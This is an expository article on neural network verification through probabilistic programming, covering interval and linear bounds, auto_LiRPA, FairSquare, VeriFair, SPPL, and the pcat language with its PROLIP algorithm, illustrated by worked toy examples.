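# Probabilistic programming languages for verifying neural networks and bounding their inputs

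## Running a neural network on ranges and distributions instead of single inputs

Neural network verification means proving statements about what a trained neural network will do. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, whereas a verifier takes a set of inputs, usually infinite, and computes bounds on the outputs that hold for every input in the set. Probabilistic programming is a mostly separate field, whose languages let a programmer express a probability distribution as a program that makes random draws.

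Probabilistic programming and neural network verification overlap because a neural network is itself a program. It maps a single input to a single output, a range of inputs to a range of outputs, and a probability distribution over inputs to a distribution over outputs, which determines how likely a bad output is. Since 2017 researchers have used this idea to build languages, algorithms, training methods and run-time checks, each of which covers part of the task. Some also restrict the inputs that a network receives.

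### The forward pass as a program

A trained network consists of fixed numbers (its weights and biases) and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The forward pass is the computation that takes the input through the network's layers to its output. It alternates between affine steps, which form weighted sums of the incoming numbers and add a constant to each, and activations, which apply a simple non-linear function to every sum. The most common activation, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), replaces negative numbers with zero.

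*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) represents the network as a graph in which each node is a small function and each edge carries a number, then writes the graph as a list of assignments, one per node. The assignments can go in any order that computes each value before it is used. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a program has no side effects, so verifying a network is a special case of verifying a program.

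Neural networks are an unusual special case of programs. Most of the difficulty in analysing ordinary programs comes from loops that may run an unpredictable number of times, and networks typically have none. Instead, they have a very large number of non-linear assignments. Even a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, unrolls into a loop-free program once the sentence's length is known.

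Goubault and Putot (2024), in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, use a toy example that is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, and two outputs, y1 and y2:

```
u1 = a - b
u2 = a + b
h1 = max(0, u1)
h2 = max(0, u2)
y1 = h1 - h2
y2 = h1 + h2
```

All the weights are 1 or −1, and all the biases are zero. For a = 1 and b = 0.5, the program gives h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 1.5, so y1 = −1 and y2 = 2. A network that classifies photographs is a much longer program of the same kind.

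### Does it always hold, and how often does it hold?

Proving anything about this program requires a specification that states precisely what the network must do, and for which inputs or with what probability. Verifiers usually split it into a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, c is a greyscale image with pixel values between 0 and 1. The precondition is that each pixel of the input image differs from the corresponding pixel of c by at most 0.1, and the postcondition is that the network predicts the same label for the input as for c. An image that meets the precondition but gets a different label is a counterexample.

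That specification is local because it covers only the neighbourhood of one image. A global specification covers inputs without reference to any example and gives a stronger guarantee. But Singh and colleagues note that global properties are hard to formulate for images and text, because a single pixel has no clear meaning. Rules are much easier to write for a controller with a handful of physical inputs, such as distance and speed.

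Goubault and Putot consider inputs a in [−2, 2] and b in [−1, 1], and the outcome in which y1 ≤ −2 and y2 ≥ 2. Suppose a designer specifies that this outcome must not occur. Qualitative verification checks whether the specification holds for every input in the region. It does not, because the input a = 1.5, b = 1 gives y1 = −2 and y2 = 3. Quantitative verification computes the probability that the specification holds when the inputs follow a stated distribution. If a and b are independent and uniform over their ranges, that probability is 1, because the unwanted outcome occurs only where b = 1 and a ≥ 1, a line segment with zero area on the edge of the region.

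Which answer matters depends on where the inputs come from. An attacker who can choose the input will pick one at the edge of the region, where sensor noise almost never lands. The less extreme event y2 ≥ 2 shows how the probability question works in general. When a ≥ 1, both ReLUs pass their input through, so y2 = 2a, which is at least 2. Everywhere else in the region y2 stays below 2, so the event has probability 1/4.

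### Probabilistic programs, and the limits of sampling

A probabilistic programming language can express the network and the distribution of its inputs in one text. Van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, adopt a standard definition: a probabilistic program is an ordinary program with two additions, a way to draw random values and a way to condition on observations. They stress the conditioning, since nearly every language can generate random numbers. For the toy network the program looks like this:

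```
a := sample Uniform(-2, 2)
b := sample Uniform(-1, 1)
h1 := max(0, a - b)
h2 := max(0, a + b)
y2 := h1 + h2
return (y2 >= 2)
```

The program defines a distribution over true and false, with probability 1/4 on true. Adding `observe(a > 0)` before the return statement discards every execution in which a is not positive, which raises the probability of true to 1/2. *Inference* means computing an explicit description of the distribution that a program specifies implicitly. For example, a program in *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) tosses two fair coins and then observes that at least one shows heads. Inference on this program yields three possible outcomes, each with probability 1/3.

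Nobody can do this by hand for larger programs, and most systems sample instead. The simplest method, rejection sampling, runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the observations, and counts the rest. Staton, in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, illustrates it with a poll of 100 voters in which a candidate leads 51 to 49. The program draws the candidate's true vote share uniformly between 0 and 1, simulates 100 votes, and records whether the share exceeds one half. The candidate wins in 58% of the runs that reproduce the poll.

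That figure is an estimate. Because the vote share is drawn uniformly, each count from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so only one run in 101 reproduces the poll. A million runs leave about 9,900 matching runs, and the proportion among them lies within one percentage point of the true value with 95% confidence.

Practical systems waste fewer runs by keeping each one and giving it a weight. In the scheme that *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (2021) describes, an observe statement multiplies the weight by the probability of the observed value. Gen and other major languages work this way, but use probability densities for continuous quantities. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) argues that this can produce ill-defined programs and answers at odds with statistical theory, which would be a problem for verification because it requires programs with an exact meaning.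 Other methods move step by step from one execution to the next, and their guarantees tend to be asymptotic. On the platform that *Venture* (2014) presents, the sampled values approach the conditioned distribution as the amount of inference goes to infinity, but this doesn't limit the error after a finite time.

Samples can still support a useful claim about the violation probability, which is the probability that an input from the stated distribution leads to an output that breaks the specification. If a million independent draws produce no violation, then with 95% confidence the violation probability is below about three in a million. This statistical certificate is enough for many purposes, but it is not a sound bound, which is a limit certain to contain the true value given the stated model. A million draws from the toy network would almost surely miss the edge b = 1, and a tester who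 relied only on them would conclude that the unwanted outcome cannot happen.

### Soundness and completeness

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) defines two desirable properties of a verifier. A verifier is sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples are genuine. It is complete if, for any network, it produces a proof or a counterexample in finite time. The paper calls a method "probably sound" if its proofs are valid only with a chosen probability. This category includes statistical certificates.

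A verifier can be sound without being complete. Suppose a specification requires a quantity g, computed from the network's output, to be at least zero, and the verifier has shown that g lies between l and u for every input in the region. If l ≥ 0, the specification holds throughout the region. If u < 0, every input in the region violates it. If l < 0 ≤ u, the result is inconclusive. A verifier that always answers "inconclusive" is sound, so soundness alone is easy to achieve, and it is more informative to measure how often a sound verifier reaches a verdict.

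Incomplete methods are a reasonable choice because the exact problems are hard. Singh and colleagues report that checking robustness is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on all cases. The probability question is harder still. Boetius and colleagues report that it is #P-complete even with uniform inputs, which puts it among problems that require counting all the solutions instead of finding one. These worst-case results don't settle which networks a verifier can handle in practice.

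Soundness also depends on how the verifier models the computation. Most verifiers reason about real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. On a graphics processor, this rounding may erase a margin of one part in a billion that holds in exact arithmetic. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) limits its reference procedure to the circuit with exact arithmetic and states that a guarantee for the program as executed by PyTorch (a standard software library for neural networks) would need a further argument about precision, the order of operations and accumulated summation error.

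### Interval bounds

The sound method that needs the least computation tracks a lower and an upper bound on each number in the network and passes both from layer to layer. It needs one rule for each kind of operation.

For an affine step z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c, where each xᵢ lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ], the smallest possible z takes lᵢ wherever the weight wᵢ is positive and uᵢ wherever it is negative. The largest z makes the opposite choices. In symbols, with w⁺ = max(w, 0) and w⁻ = min(w, 0):

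- lower limit of z = Σ (wᵢ⁺ lᵢ + wᵢ⁻ uᵢ) + c
- upper limit of z = Σ (wᵢ⁺ uᵢ + wᵢ⁻ lᵢ) + c

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its rule is simply to apply it to both ends: [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The same reasoning covers any other non-decreasing activation, such as the sigmoid. Applied line by line to the toy network, the rules give:

| Forward pass | Value at a = 1, b = 0.5 | Interval for a in [−2, 2], b in [−1, 1] |
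|---|---|---|
| u1 = a − b | 0.5 | [−2 − 1, 2 + 1] = [−3, 3] |
| u2 = a + b | 1.5 | [−2 − 1, 2 + 1] = [−3, 3] |
| h1 = max(0, u1) | 0.5 | [0, 3] |
| h2 = max(0, u2) | 1.5 | [0, 3] |
| y1 = h1 − h2 | −1 | [0 − 3, 3 − 0] = [−3, 3] |
| y2 = h1 + h2 | 2 | [0 + 0, 3 + 3] = [0, 6] |

The true ranges are narrower, with y1 in [−2, 2] and y2 in [0, 4]. The range for y1 holds because u1 and u2 differ by 2b, which is at most 2 in absolute value, and ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. The maximum of y2 is 2a = 4, at a = 2.

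The gap arises when the program combines h1 and h2. Both rules are exact for the step they describe, and the intervals for u1, u2, h1 and h2 are the true ranges of those numbers. But h1 and h2 depend on the same a and b, and a pair of intervals doesn't record this shared dependence, so the last two lines have to allow every combination of a value from [0, 3] with another value from [0, 3]. For example, y2 = 6 would need both a − b = 3 and a + b = 3, which forces a = 3, outside the region.

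Goubault and Putot call this the wrapping effect and show it geometrically. The pairs (u1, u2) that the network can produce fill a tilted rectangle with an area of 16. The intervals describe the upright box around it, which has an area of 36, so more than half of the box consists of points that no input reaches. Every further affine layer wraps another box around the previous one, so the excess compounds in a deep network.

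### Turning a forward pass into a program that computes bounds

The right-hand column of the table is a program with the same lines in the same order as the forward pass, except that each variable holds a pair of numbers and each operation is replaced by its bounding version. The translation is mechanical, so software can do it.

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, the best-known tool for this. LiRPA stands for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis". Earlier implementations each handled one architecture, so anyone who wanted bounds for a new one had to derive and program them by hand. Xu and colleagues compare this to working out gradients by hand before automatic differentiation. Their library reads the graph of operations from an ordinary PyTorch model and looks up a bounding rule for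 each node. Xu and colleagues prove that, if each rule is valid, the bounds the library assembles by working backward from the output are valid for any graph without cycles.

In the example in auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start*, the programmer defines the model as usual, wraps it in a `BoundedModule`, and specifies a region in which every input number may move by up to 0.1. Calling `compute_bounds` then returns a lower and an upper limit for each output. The wrapped model can still compute ordinary predictions from single inputs.

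According to auto_LiRPA's *API Usage*, every operation in the library has a class with several methods. `forward` computes the operation's normal value, `interval_propagate` computes its interval, and `bound_forward` and `bound_backward` compute linear bounds. Non-decreasing operations get a default interval rule. If the library lacks an operation, the user must work out valid bounding rules for it, write them as a class, and register that class as auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* explains. The bounds are differentiable with respect to the weights, so training can adjust the weights to raise or lower the bounds.

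### Linear bounds

Linear bounds recover some of the precision that intervals lose. They bound each neuron's value below and above with two linear functions of earlier neurons instead of two constants. CROWN and DeepPoly are the standard methods of this type.

An affine step is already linear, but a ReLU needs a linear approximation when the bounds l and u on its input satisfy l < 0 < u. Its upper bound is then the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). Its lower bound can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. The method starts at an output and works backward, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line according to the sign of its coefficient, until only the network's inputs remain. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the matrix form, in which each step back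 multiplies the current coefficients by a diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes and by the layer's weight matrix.

In the toy network both ReLUs have inputs in [−3, 3], so the slope of the upper line is 3/6 = 1/2:

- h1 ≤ ½(a − b) + 3/2
- h2 ≤ ½(a + b) + 3/2

Adding them cancels the terms in b, which could not happen with intervals, and gives y2 ≤ a + 3. Since a is at most 2, the upper bound on y2 is 5 instead of 6. That is low enough to prove a specification that y2 must never exceed 5.5.

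The upper limit on y1 = h1 − h2 depends on the lower line of h2, whose slope can be chosen freely. CROWN's usual rule sets the slope to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise. Here the slope is 0, which gives a limit of 3, no better than with intervals. A slope of 1/2 would give y1 ≤ 3/2 − b, and so a limit of 2.5. α-CROWN, a refinement also included in auto_LiRPA, searches for good slopes numerically.

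| Method | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−3, 3] | [0, 6] |
| Linear bounds, CROWN's usual slopes | [−3, 3] | [0, 5] |
| Linear bounds, best slope for each limit | [−2.5, 2.5] | [0, 5] |
| True range | [−2, 2] | [0, 4] |

Xu and colleagues work through a slightly larger network with two hidden layers. Interval arithmetic bounds its single output within [−56, 32], and the backward linear method narrows this to about [−42, 24.3]. Checking the corners of the network's linear pieces gives the true range, about [−33, 18.9].

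The extra precision takes more time to compute. Propagating intervals takes roughly as long as an ordinary forward pass, since it tracks only two numbers per neuron instead of one. A backward linear pass multiplies this time by the number of outputs. It also needs bounds on the input of every ReLU, and computing those with further backward passes multiplies the time by the number of neurons, which is too slow for large graphs. A common compromise uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds only for the output.

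The choice of bounds can determine how much a verifier can prove about a real network. Xu and colleagues tested a normally trained transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that classified the sentiment of sentences with 82.0% accuracy. When one word could be replaced by a synonym, intervals certified the correct answer for 0.6% of the test sentences, while a combination of forward and backward linear bounds certified 65.0%. With six substitutions, the linear bounds certified 38.7%. Linear bounds don't always help, however. On a normally trained recurrent network, none of the methods they tried certified more than 0.6%.

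Singh and colleagues report that custom methods of this family can handle networks with up to a million neurons or more than 100 layers. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which uses auto_LiRPA as its core library, won the field's annual competition in 2025, according to Verified Intelligence's *auto_LiRPA* page.

Other shapes besides boxes and linear limits include the zonotope, which represents each neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise variables between −1 and 1. The neurons share these variables, so a zonotope can represent the tilted rectangle from the toy network's first layer exactly. No shape is best for every network, and each new shape needs its own rules. A mistake in any of these rules can invalidate the proofs without warning.

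One response is to write the rules in a dedicated language. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents such a language and a procedure for checking that the rules are sound for any acyclic network architecture, though its preliminary version could not handle activations such as the sigmoid. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) develops the automatic check further. These rules describe one neuron at a time, but fast code has to process whole layers. In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) present Neuton, a compiler that translates the rules into layer-level code. DeepPoly takes about 20 lines in the source language. They compiled eight methods, four of which nobody had run on a real network before, and tested them on 32 networks. Where hand-optimised libraries existed, the compiled code ran at competitive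 speeds.

All of these methods bound the outputs over a region but ignore how likely each part of the region is. A single pass therefore helps little with the probability question. If we know only that y2 lies in [0, 5], the probability that y2 ≥ 2 could be anything from 0 to 1, although the answer is 1/4. A useful bound on the probability also requires the input distribution, typically by splitting the region into pieces and adding up the probabilities of those where the output bounds settle whether y2 ≥ 2.

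## FairSquare: a classifier and its population written as one probabilistic program

FairSquare is an early verifier that works piece by piece in this way. It takes one program that generates random people and another that makes a decision about each of them, and tries to prove that the decisions treat a minority group fairly. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues sketched the idea in *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) and developed it in *FairSquare* (2017). The decision program can be a decision tree (nested if-else tests), a support vector machine (here, a weighted sum of the inputs compared with a threshold) or a small ReLU network.

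### Fairness as a ratio of probabilities

The running example is about hiring. In the code below, the first four lines are the *population model*, a probabilistic program that takes no input and returns a random applicant. The last two lines are the decision program.

```
ethnicity := sample Normal(0, 10)
colRank   := sample Normal(25, 10)
yExp      := sample Normal(10, 5)
if ethnicity > 10: colRank := colRank + 5

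expRank := yExp - colRank
hire    := (colRank <= 5) or (expRank > -5)
```

Normal(m, s) has mean m and standard deviation s. The variable colRank is the rank of the applicant's college (lower is better), yExp is years of work experience, and an ethnicity value above 10 marks a member of the minority. The decision program reads the college rank but not the ethnicity, and minority applicants tend to come from worse-ranked colleges.

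The specification compares the two hiring rates:

P(hire | minority) / P(hire | not minority) > 1 − ε

Later papers call this condition demographic parity, but Albarghouthi and colleagues use that name for a stricter version that also bounds the ratio from above. The usual threshold is 0.8. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, trace it to the "80% rule", a legal guideline under which minority candidates should receive job offers at a rate at least 80% of the majority's. FairSquare's hiring example uses 0.9, and its experiments use 0.85.

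The hiring rates in this small example can be calculated from the normal distribution. The program hires about 9.0% of minority applicants and 18.6% of the others, a ratio of 0.48, so it fails at any of these thresholds. Albarghouthi and colleagues then give experience more weight by changing one line to `expRank := 5*yExp - colRank`. The ratio rises to about 0.95, and FairSquare proves that the new program meets the 0.9 threshold.

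A simpler test would change only an applicant's ethnicity and check whether the decision changes. The original hiring program passes that test because it ignores ethnicity. Boetius and colleagues consider such a test insufficient because a designer can satisfy it by withholding the protected attribute. Demographic parity detects ethnicity's indirect effect on the decision, but it requires a population model.

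### From programs to boxes

FairSquare first rewrites the ratio without conditional probabilities, which leaves three numbers to bound: P(minority), P(hire and minority) and P(hire and not minority). For each one it translates both programs into a logical formula. An assignment becomes an equation and an if statement becomes a pair of implications, while each random draw becomes a free variable. After eliminating the intermediate variables, the formula for "hire and not minority" is:

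ethnicity ≤ 10 and (colRank ≤ 5 or yExp − colRank > −5)

The formula describes a region in three-dimensional space, with one dimension per random draw. The region's probability is the integral of the joint density over it, which usually has no closed form. The probability of a box is much easier to compute because the draws are independent. It is the product of one factor per variable, F(u) − F(l), where F is the variable's cumulative distribution function and l and u are the ends of its range. FairSquare therefore searches for boxes that lie entirely inside the region and adds up their probabilities.

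Five hand-picked boxes show how this works for applicants outside the minority. The factor 0.841 is the probability that ethnicity ≤ 10.

| Box, with ethnicity ≤ 10 | Decision | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| colRank ≤ 5, any yExp | hire | 0.841 × 0.023 × 1 = 0.019 |
| 5 < colRank ≤ 15, yExp > 10 | hire | 0.841 × 0.136 × 0.5 = 0.057 |
| 15 < colRank ≤ 20, yExp > 15 | hire | 0.841 × 0.150 × 0.159 = 0.020 |
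| 15 < colRank ≤ 20, yExp ≤ 10 | reject | 0.841 × 0.150 × 0.5 = 0.063 |
| colRank > 20, yExp ≤ 15 | reject | 0.841 × 0.691 × 0.841 = 0.489 |

The probabilities of the three "hire" boxes add up to 0.096, a lower bound on P(hire and not minority). The two "reject" boxes and everyone with ethnicity above 10 (0.159) lie outside the region and add up to 0.711, which gives an upper bound of 0.289. The true value is 0.156.

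The ratio is at least the lower bound on the minority's hiring rate divided by the upper bound on the other group's rate, and at most the minority's upper bound divided by the other group's lower bound. With the corresponding boxes for minority applicants, the ratio lies between 0.15 and 2.15. This range contains the threshold, so FairSquare would add boxes until the whole range lies on one side of it.

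FairSquare finds the boxes with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula that can include arithmetic. The unknowns are the box's lower and upper bounds in each dimension, and the formula requires every point in the box to lie in the region. A requirement about every point is hard for a solver to handle, so FairSquare first converts the formula into an equivalent one that constrains only the bounds, a step called quantifier elimination. For the region x ≥ y ≥ 0, for example, the converted formula requires the box's smallest x to be at least its largest y, and its smallest y to be at least zero. After finding each box, FairSquare adds a constraint that prevents later boxes from overlapping it.

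Without further constraints, the solver could keep returning tiny boxes in improbable parts of the region forever. FairSquare prevents this by approximating each density with a step function, which the solver can handle, and requiring each box to have at least a certain probability along each dimension. It lowers this threshold when no such box remains. It also extends each box as far as the region allows. The approximation only guides the search. FairSquare adds up probabilities from the true distributions, so the bounds are sound. They remain sound despite rounding because FairSquare calculates with exact fractions and rounds the values of F down.

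Albarghouthi and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true probabilities, so FairSquare eventually reaches a verdict unless the ratio equals the threshold exactly. This may take a long time because no finite number of boxes can fill the space under a slanted boundary, just as stairs leave gaps under a ramp. A neuron that combines two inputs usually creates such a boundary.

### What FairSquare could prove

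The benchmark uses census data on income to test whether a classifier assigns high salaries to women at a rate at least 85% of that for men. Albarghouthi and colleagues trained eleven classifiers, added modified versions of two of them that favour women, and paired each of the thirteen with each of three population models. One population model treats all attributes as independent, and the other two are Bayesian networks, in which some attributes depend on others. FairSquare settled 32 of the 39 problems within 15 minutes each, 21 as fair and 11 as unfair.

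The neural networks were tiny, with two or three inputs and a single hidden layer of one or two neurons. Even so, they were among the hardest cases:

| Network | Independent attributes | Bayesian network 1 | Bayesian network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 1 neuron | fair, 22 s | fair, 456 s | fair, 133 s |
| 2 inputs, 2 neurons | fair, 28 s | fair, 237 s | fair, 234 s |
| 3 inputs, 2 neurons | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |

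The times exclude quantifier elimination, which took up to another 18 seconds. For the largest network with independent attributes, 15 minutes of search showed only that the ratio lay between 0.03 and 674.7.

The verdicts depended heavily on the population model. None of the decision trees uses a person's sex as an input, so all of them are fair if the attributes are independent. With the Bayesian networks, three of the five trees were unfair. A proof of fairness is therefore only as relevant as the population model is accurate. One of the unfair trees became fair under all three population models when the researchers gave it a 15% chance of overturning a low-salary decision, which reduced its accuracy from 79% to 76%.

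### VeriFair: sampling for larger networks

Bastani and colleagues kept the population model and the fairness ratio but gave up certainty in the verdict. Their tool, VeriFair, draws random members of each group, runs the classifier on them and counts the favourable decisions. It doesn't use the classifier's internals, so the time it takes depends on the number of runs and the length of each.

That number depends on how close the ratio is to the threshold, which nobody knows in advance. Standard error bounds such as Hoeffding's inequality assume a fixed number of samples. A tester who checks after every draw and stops at the first clear result has many chances to be wrong, and the standard bound doesn't account for them. VeriFair uses an *adaptive* bound, which stays valid whenever the sampling stops. After n draws, the estimated rate is within ε of the true rate, except with probability δ,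 where

ε = √( [ 3/5 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + 5/9 · ln(24/δ) ] / n )

If the tester accepts a total error probability of 10⁻¹⁰, split equally between the two groups, the formula gives a margin of 1.3 percentage points after 100,000 draws from a group. Hoeffding's inequality would give 1.1 points for a sample size fixed beforehand, so being able to stop at any time widens the margin by only about 0.2 points. VeriFair stops when the margins on both rates are narrow enough to show that the ratio is above or below the threshold.

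With that error probability, VeriFair settled all 39 FairSquare problems in under 200 seconds each and was faster than FairSquare on 30 of them. VeriFair took 6 seconds on the largest network with independent attributes, which FairSquare solved in 436 seconds on Bastani and colleagues' machine. Sampling was slower on some of the easy problems, including a decision tree with 14 tests that took VeriFair 120 seconds and FairSquare 4.

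The larger experiment was far beyond what FairSquare could handle. Its classifier was a recurrent network that predicts whether a sketch shows a dog, and its population model was a second network that generates sketches. Together they had about 16 million parameters. The specification was *equal opportunity*, which compares the two groups' rates only among people who deserve the favourable outcome. Here, the classifier had to recognise dogs drawn outside the United States at no less than 85% of the rate for dogs drawn by Americans. After 28,000 sketches and about ten minutes, VeriFair found the classifier unfair, with a ratio of about 0.59.

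An error probability of 10⁻¹⁰ is negligible for most purposes, and the run that achieved it took only twice as long as one with 10⁻⁵. A ratio near the threshold increases the running time far more. When Bastani and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.60, the run took 84 hours, and at 0.59 it had not reached a verdict after 96 hours. VeriFair also performs poorly when the specification conditions on a rare event, because it uses rejection sampling. Its verdict is only a statistical certificate, which does not protect against an attacker who chooses the input.

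The sketch result also applies only to sketches like those the second network generates, which may differ from what people draw. Bastani and colleagues suggest running VeriFair on real people as they arrive, which removes the need for a population model. An unfair classifier would then stay in use until VeriFair detected it.

### SPPL: exact answers for a restricted language

Saad, Rinard and Mansinghka (2020) took the opposite approach in *SPPL* (Sum-Product Probabilistic Language), restricting the programs so that exact answers take little computation. SPPL translates a program into a graph whose leaves are one-variable distributions. A product node combines independent parts, and a sum node mixes alternatives with given weights.

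A simplified hiring example from Bastani and colleagues fits this form. Half the applicants are men. College rank follows Normal(25, 10) for everyone, while experience follows Normal(15, 5) for men and Normal(10, 5) for women. The program offers a job if the rank is at most 5 or the experience exceeds 5 years. The graph's sum node has one branch for men and one for women, each with weight ½, and each branch is a product of two normal distributions. The program rejects a man with probability 0.977 × 0.023 = 0.022 and a woman with probability 0.977 × 0.159 = 0.155. The offer rates are 97.8% and 84.5%, and their ratio is 0.86, which passes the 80% rule but would fail FairSquare's threshold of 0.9.

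SPPL can do this because each test in the program reads a single variable, so the tests divide the space into finitely many boxes. The language forbids computing a new variable from two random ones. That excludes the line `expRank := yExp - colRank` in FairSquare's example, as well as neural networks and support vector machines.

Saad and colleagues could therefore run only the 15 decision-tree problems from the FairSquare benchmark. SPPL solved each in at most 0.12 seconds, including one on which FairSquare timed out, and was up to 3,500 times faster than VeriFair. Their results table lists the smallest tree as unfair when attributes are independent, but the FairSquare and VeriFair papers list it as fair. Saad and colleagues' entry looks like a mistake, since a tree that ignores sex must have a ratio of 1 in that case.

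### Later tools

Newer methods outperform FairSquare on its own benchmark. The branch-and-bound verifier by Boetius and colleagues solved four more of the network problems within 15 minutes. On the problems both tools solved, its median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare. Sampling like VeriFair's now also produces confidence intervals for language models.

Group fairness is still a specialised feature in verification tools. *NNV3*, a general verification toolbox released in September 2026, certifies counterfactual fairness and individual fairness, which requires similar decisions for similar people, but leaves group fairness to future work.

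## pcat and PROLIP: a small probabilistic language for neural networks

FairSquare needs a population model written by hand. That is feasible for people described by a few numbers, but nobody can write down the distribution of handwritten digits or photographs. Bastani and colleagues' sketch experiment used a second neural network as the model instead, but VeriFair could only sample from it. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, set out to prove statements about such a pair of networks. Their language, pcat, expresses both networks as a single probabilistic program, and their algorithm, PROLIP, computes sound bounds for that program one box at a time.

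### The language

The name pcat stands for "probabilistic conditional affine transformations", which covers nearly everything in the language. Every variable holds a vector of real numbers, and there are five kinds of statement:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| `y := W x + c` | an affine step with a constant matrix W and a constant vector c |
| `y := sample Normal(0, 1)` | fills y with independent draws from the standard normal distribution |
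| `s1; s2` | runs s1, then s2 |
| `if b: s1 else: s2` | runs s1 or s2, depending on the test b |
| `skip` | does nothing |

A test compares one entry of a vector with zero or with another entry. Programs can combine tests using "and" and "not". ReLU takes one conditional per neuron. If the entry is negative, the program multiplies the vector by a matrix that sets that entry to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Convolution is an affine step with a large matrix, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, is a series of comparisons.

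The language has no loops, so every program terminates. The matrices are constants, so a pcat program describes a trained network, not the training. The random draws always have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The language has no observe statement, so pcat programs cannot condition on observations. GuBPI, a later system, bounds programs that do. Affine steps and comparisons can produce only piecewise linear functions, which excludes the sigmoid and tanh.

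Mangal and colleagues describe pcat as a toy language for analysis and did not intend it for writing programs. The published code, ksarangmath's *prolip*, reads the two networks from files in ONNX, a common format for exchanging neural networks.

PROLIP works on programs of one form: sample z, run a generator g, run the network f. The vector z is called the latent vector. The generator is a network that someone has trained to turn random numbers into realistic data, such as the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN) or the decoder of a variational autoencoder. Here is a small program of this form, in which f is the toy network from the first section and g just doubles one of two latent numbers:

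```
z := sample Normal(0, 1)
x := [2 0; 0 1] z                  # generator g
u := [1 -1; 1 1] x                 # network f
if u[1] < 0: u := [0 0; 0 1] u
if u[2] < 0: u := [1 0; 0 0] u
y := [1 -1; 1 1] u
```

A semicolon inside brackets starts a new row of the matrix.

### Probabilistic Lipschitzness

A function is k-Lipschitz if the distance between any two outputs is at most k times the distance between their inputs. When k is small, a small change in the input cannot cause a large change in the output. Here, *Lipschitz* describes the scores that a classifier computes for each label, not the label itself. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that a label jumps from one value to another, so a classifier cannot be strictly Lipschitz unless it always gives the same answer.

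A Lipschitz bound k on the scores still guarantees that small enough input changes don't change the label. Suppose the highest score exceeds every other score by at least m. If the input moves by a Euclidean distance t, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2·k·t, so the label stays the same as long as t is below m/(√2·k). Given k, computing this threshold takes one forward pass to find m and one division.

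Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a probabilistic version of the property because they found the existing definitions of robustness unsuitable for networks that face no attacker. They consider local robustness too strong, since some points in the neighbourhood of an input may almost never occur, and also too weak, since it guarantees nothing about inputs that nobody has selected for checking. Requiring it around every possible input is stronger still, and most real networks would fail. Their alternative, which the 2020 paper calls *probabilistic Lipschitzness*, is:

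P( ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k·‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here x and x′ are drawn independently from the input distribution. The condition limits the requirement to pairs at most r apart, and ε is the share of those pairs that may violate the requirement. With ε = 0 and no distance limit, this is essentially the ordinary Lipschitz property.

In pcat the input distribution is the distribution of g's outputs when its inputs are normal noise. Unlike a hand-written distribution, it can be learned from examples, and all its randomness comes from relatively few independent normal variables, so the probability of a latent box has a simple formula. The generator in the experiments below uses 100 latent variables to produce an MNIST image (a small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit) with 784 pixels.

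As with VeriFair's sketches, any guarantee depends on the generator. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that also puts generative models into specifications, acknowledges this limitation but notes that a failed proof can still be informative. Someone can inspect the counterexample and judge whether the tested network is at fault or the generator produced something unrealistic, perhaps because it had too little training data of that kind.

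The property also covers less than its name suggests. The generator produces both x and x′, so they are two separately generated images that happen to be close. A photograph and a copy with sensor noise are a different kind of pair, because the generator generally cannot produce the noisy copy. Close pairs are also rare. Two independent draws of 100 normal numbers typically lie about 14 apart in the latent space, so the condition may select a very small and atypical part of the distribution.

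### How PROLIP analyses one box

The Lipschitz property compares two runs of the network, whereas most program analyses consider one run at a time. The 2019 proposal therefore placed two copies of the network side by side and worked backward from the violation to the pairs of inputs that could cause it. Mangal (2020), in *Reasoning About Programs in Statistically Modeled First-Order Environments*, explains that this was impractical because the number of regions needed to describe a violation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and because estimating the regions' probability requires sampling, which yields only a statistical certificate.

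PROLIP uses derivatives instead. The Jacobian of f is the matrix of its partial derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. Its *operator norm* is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If this norm is at most k everywhere in a box, then f is k-Lipschitz there, because the straight line between any two points in the box stays inside it, and the output changes at a rate of at most k along that line.

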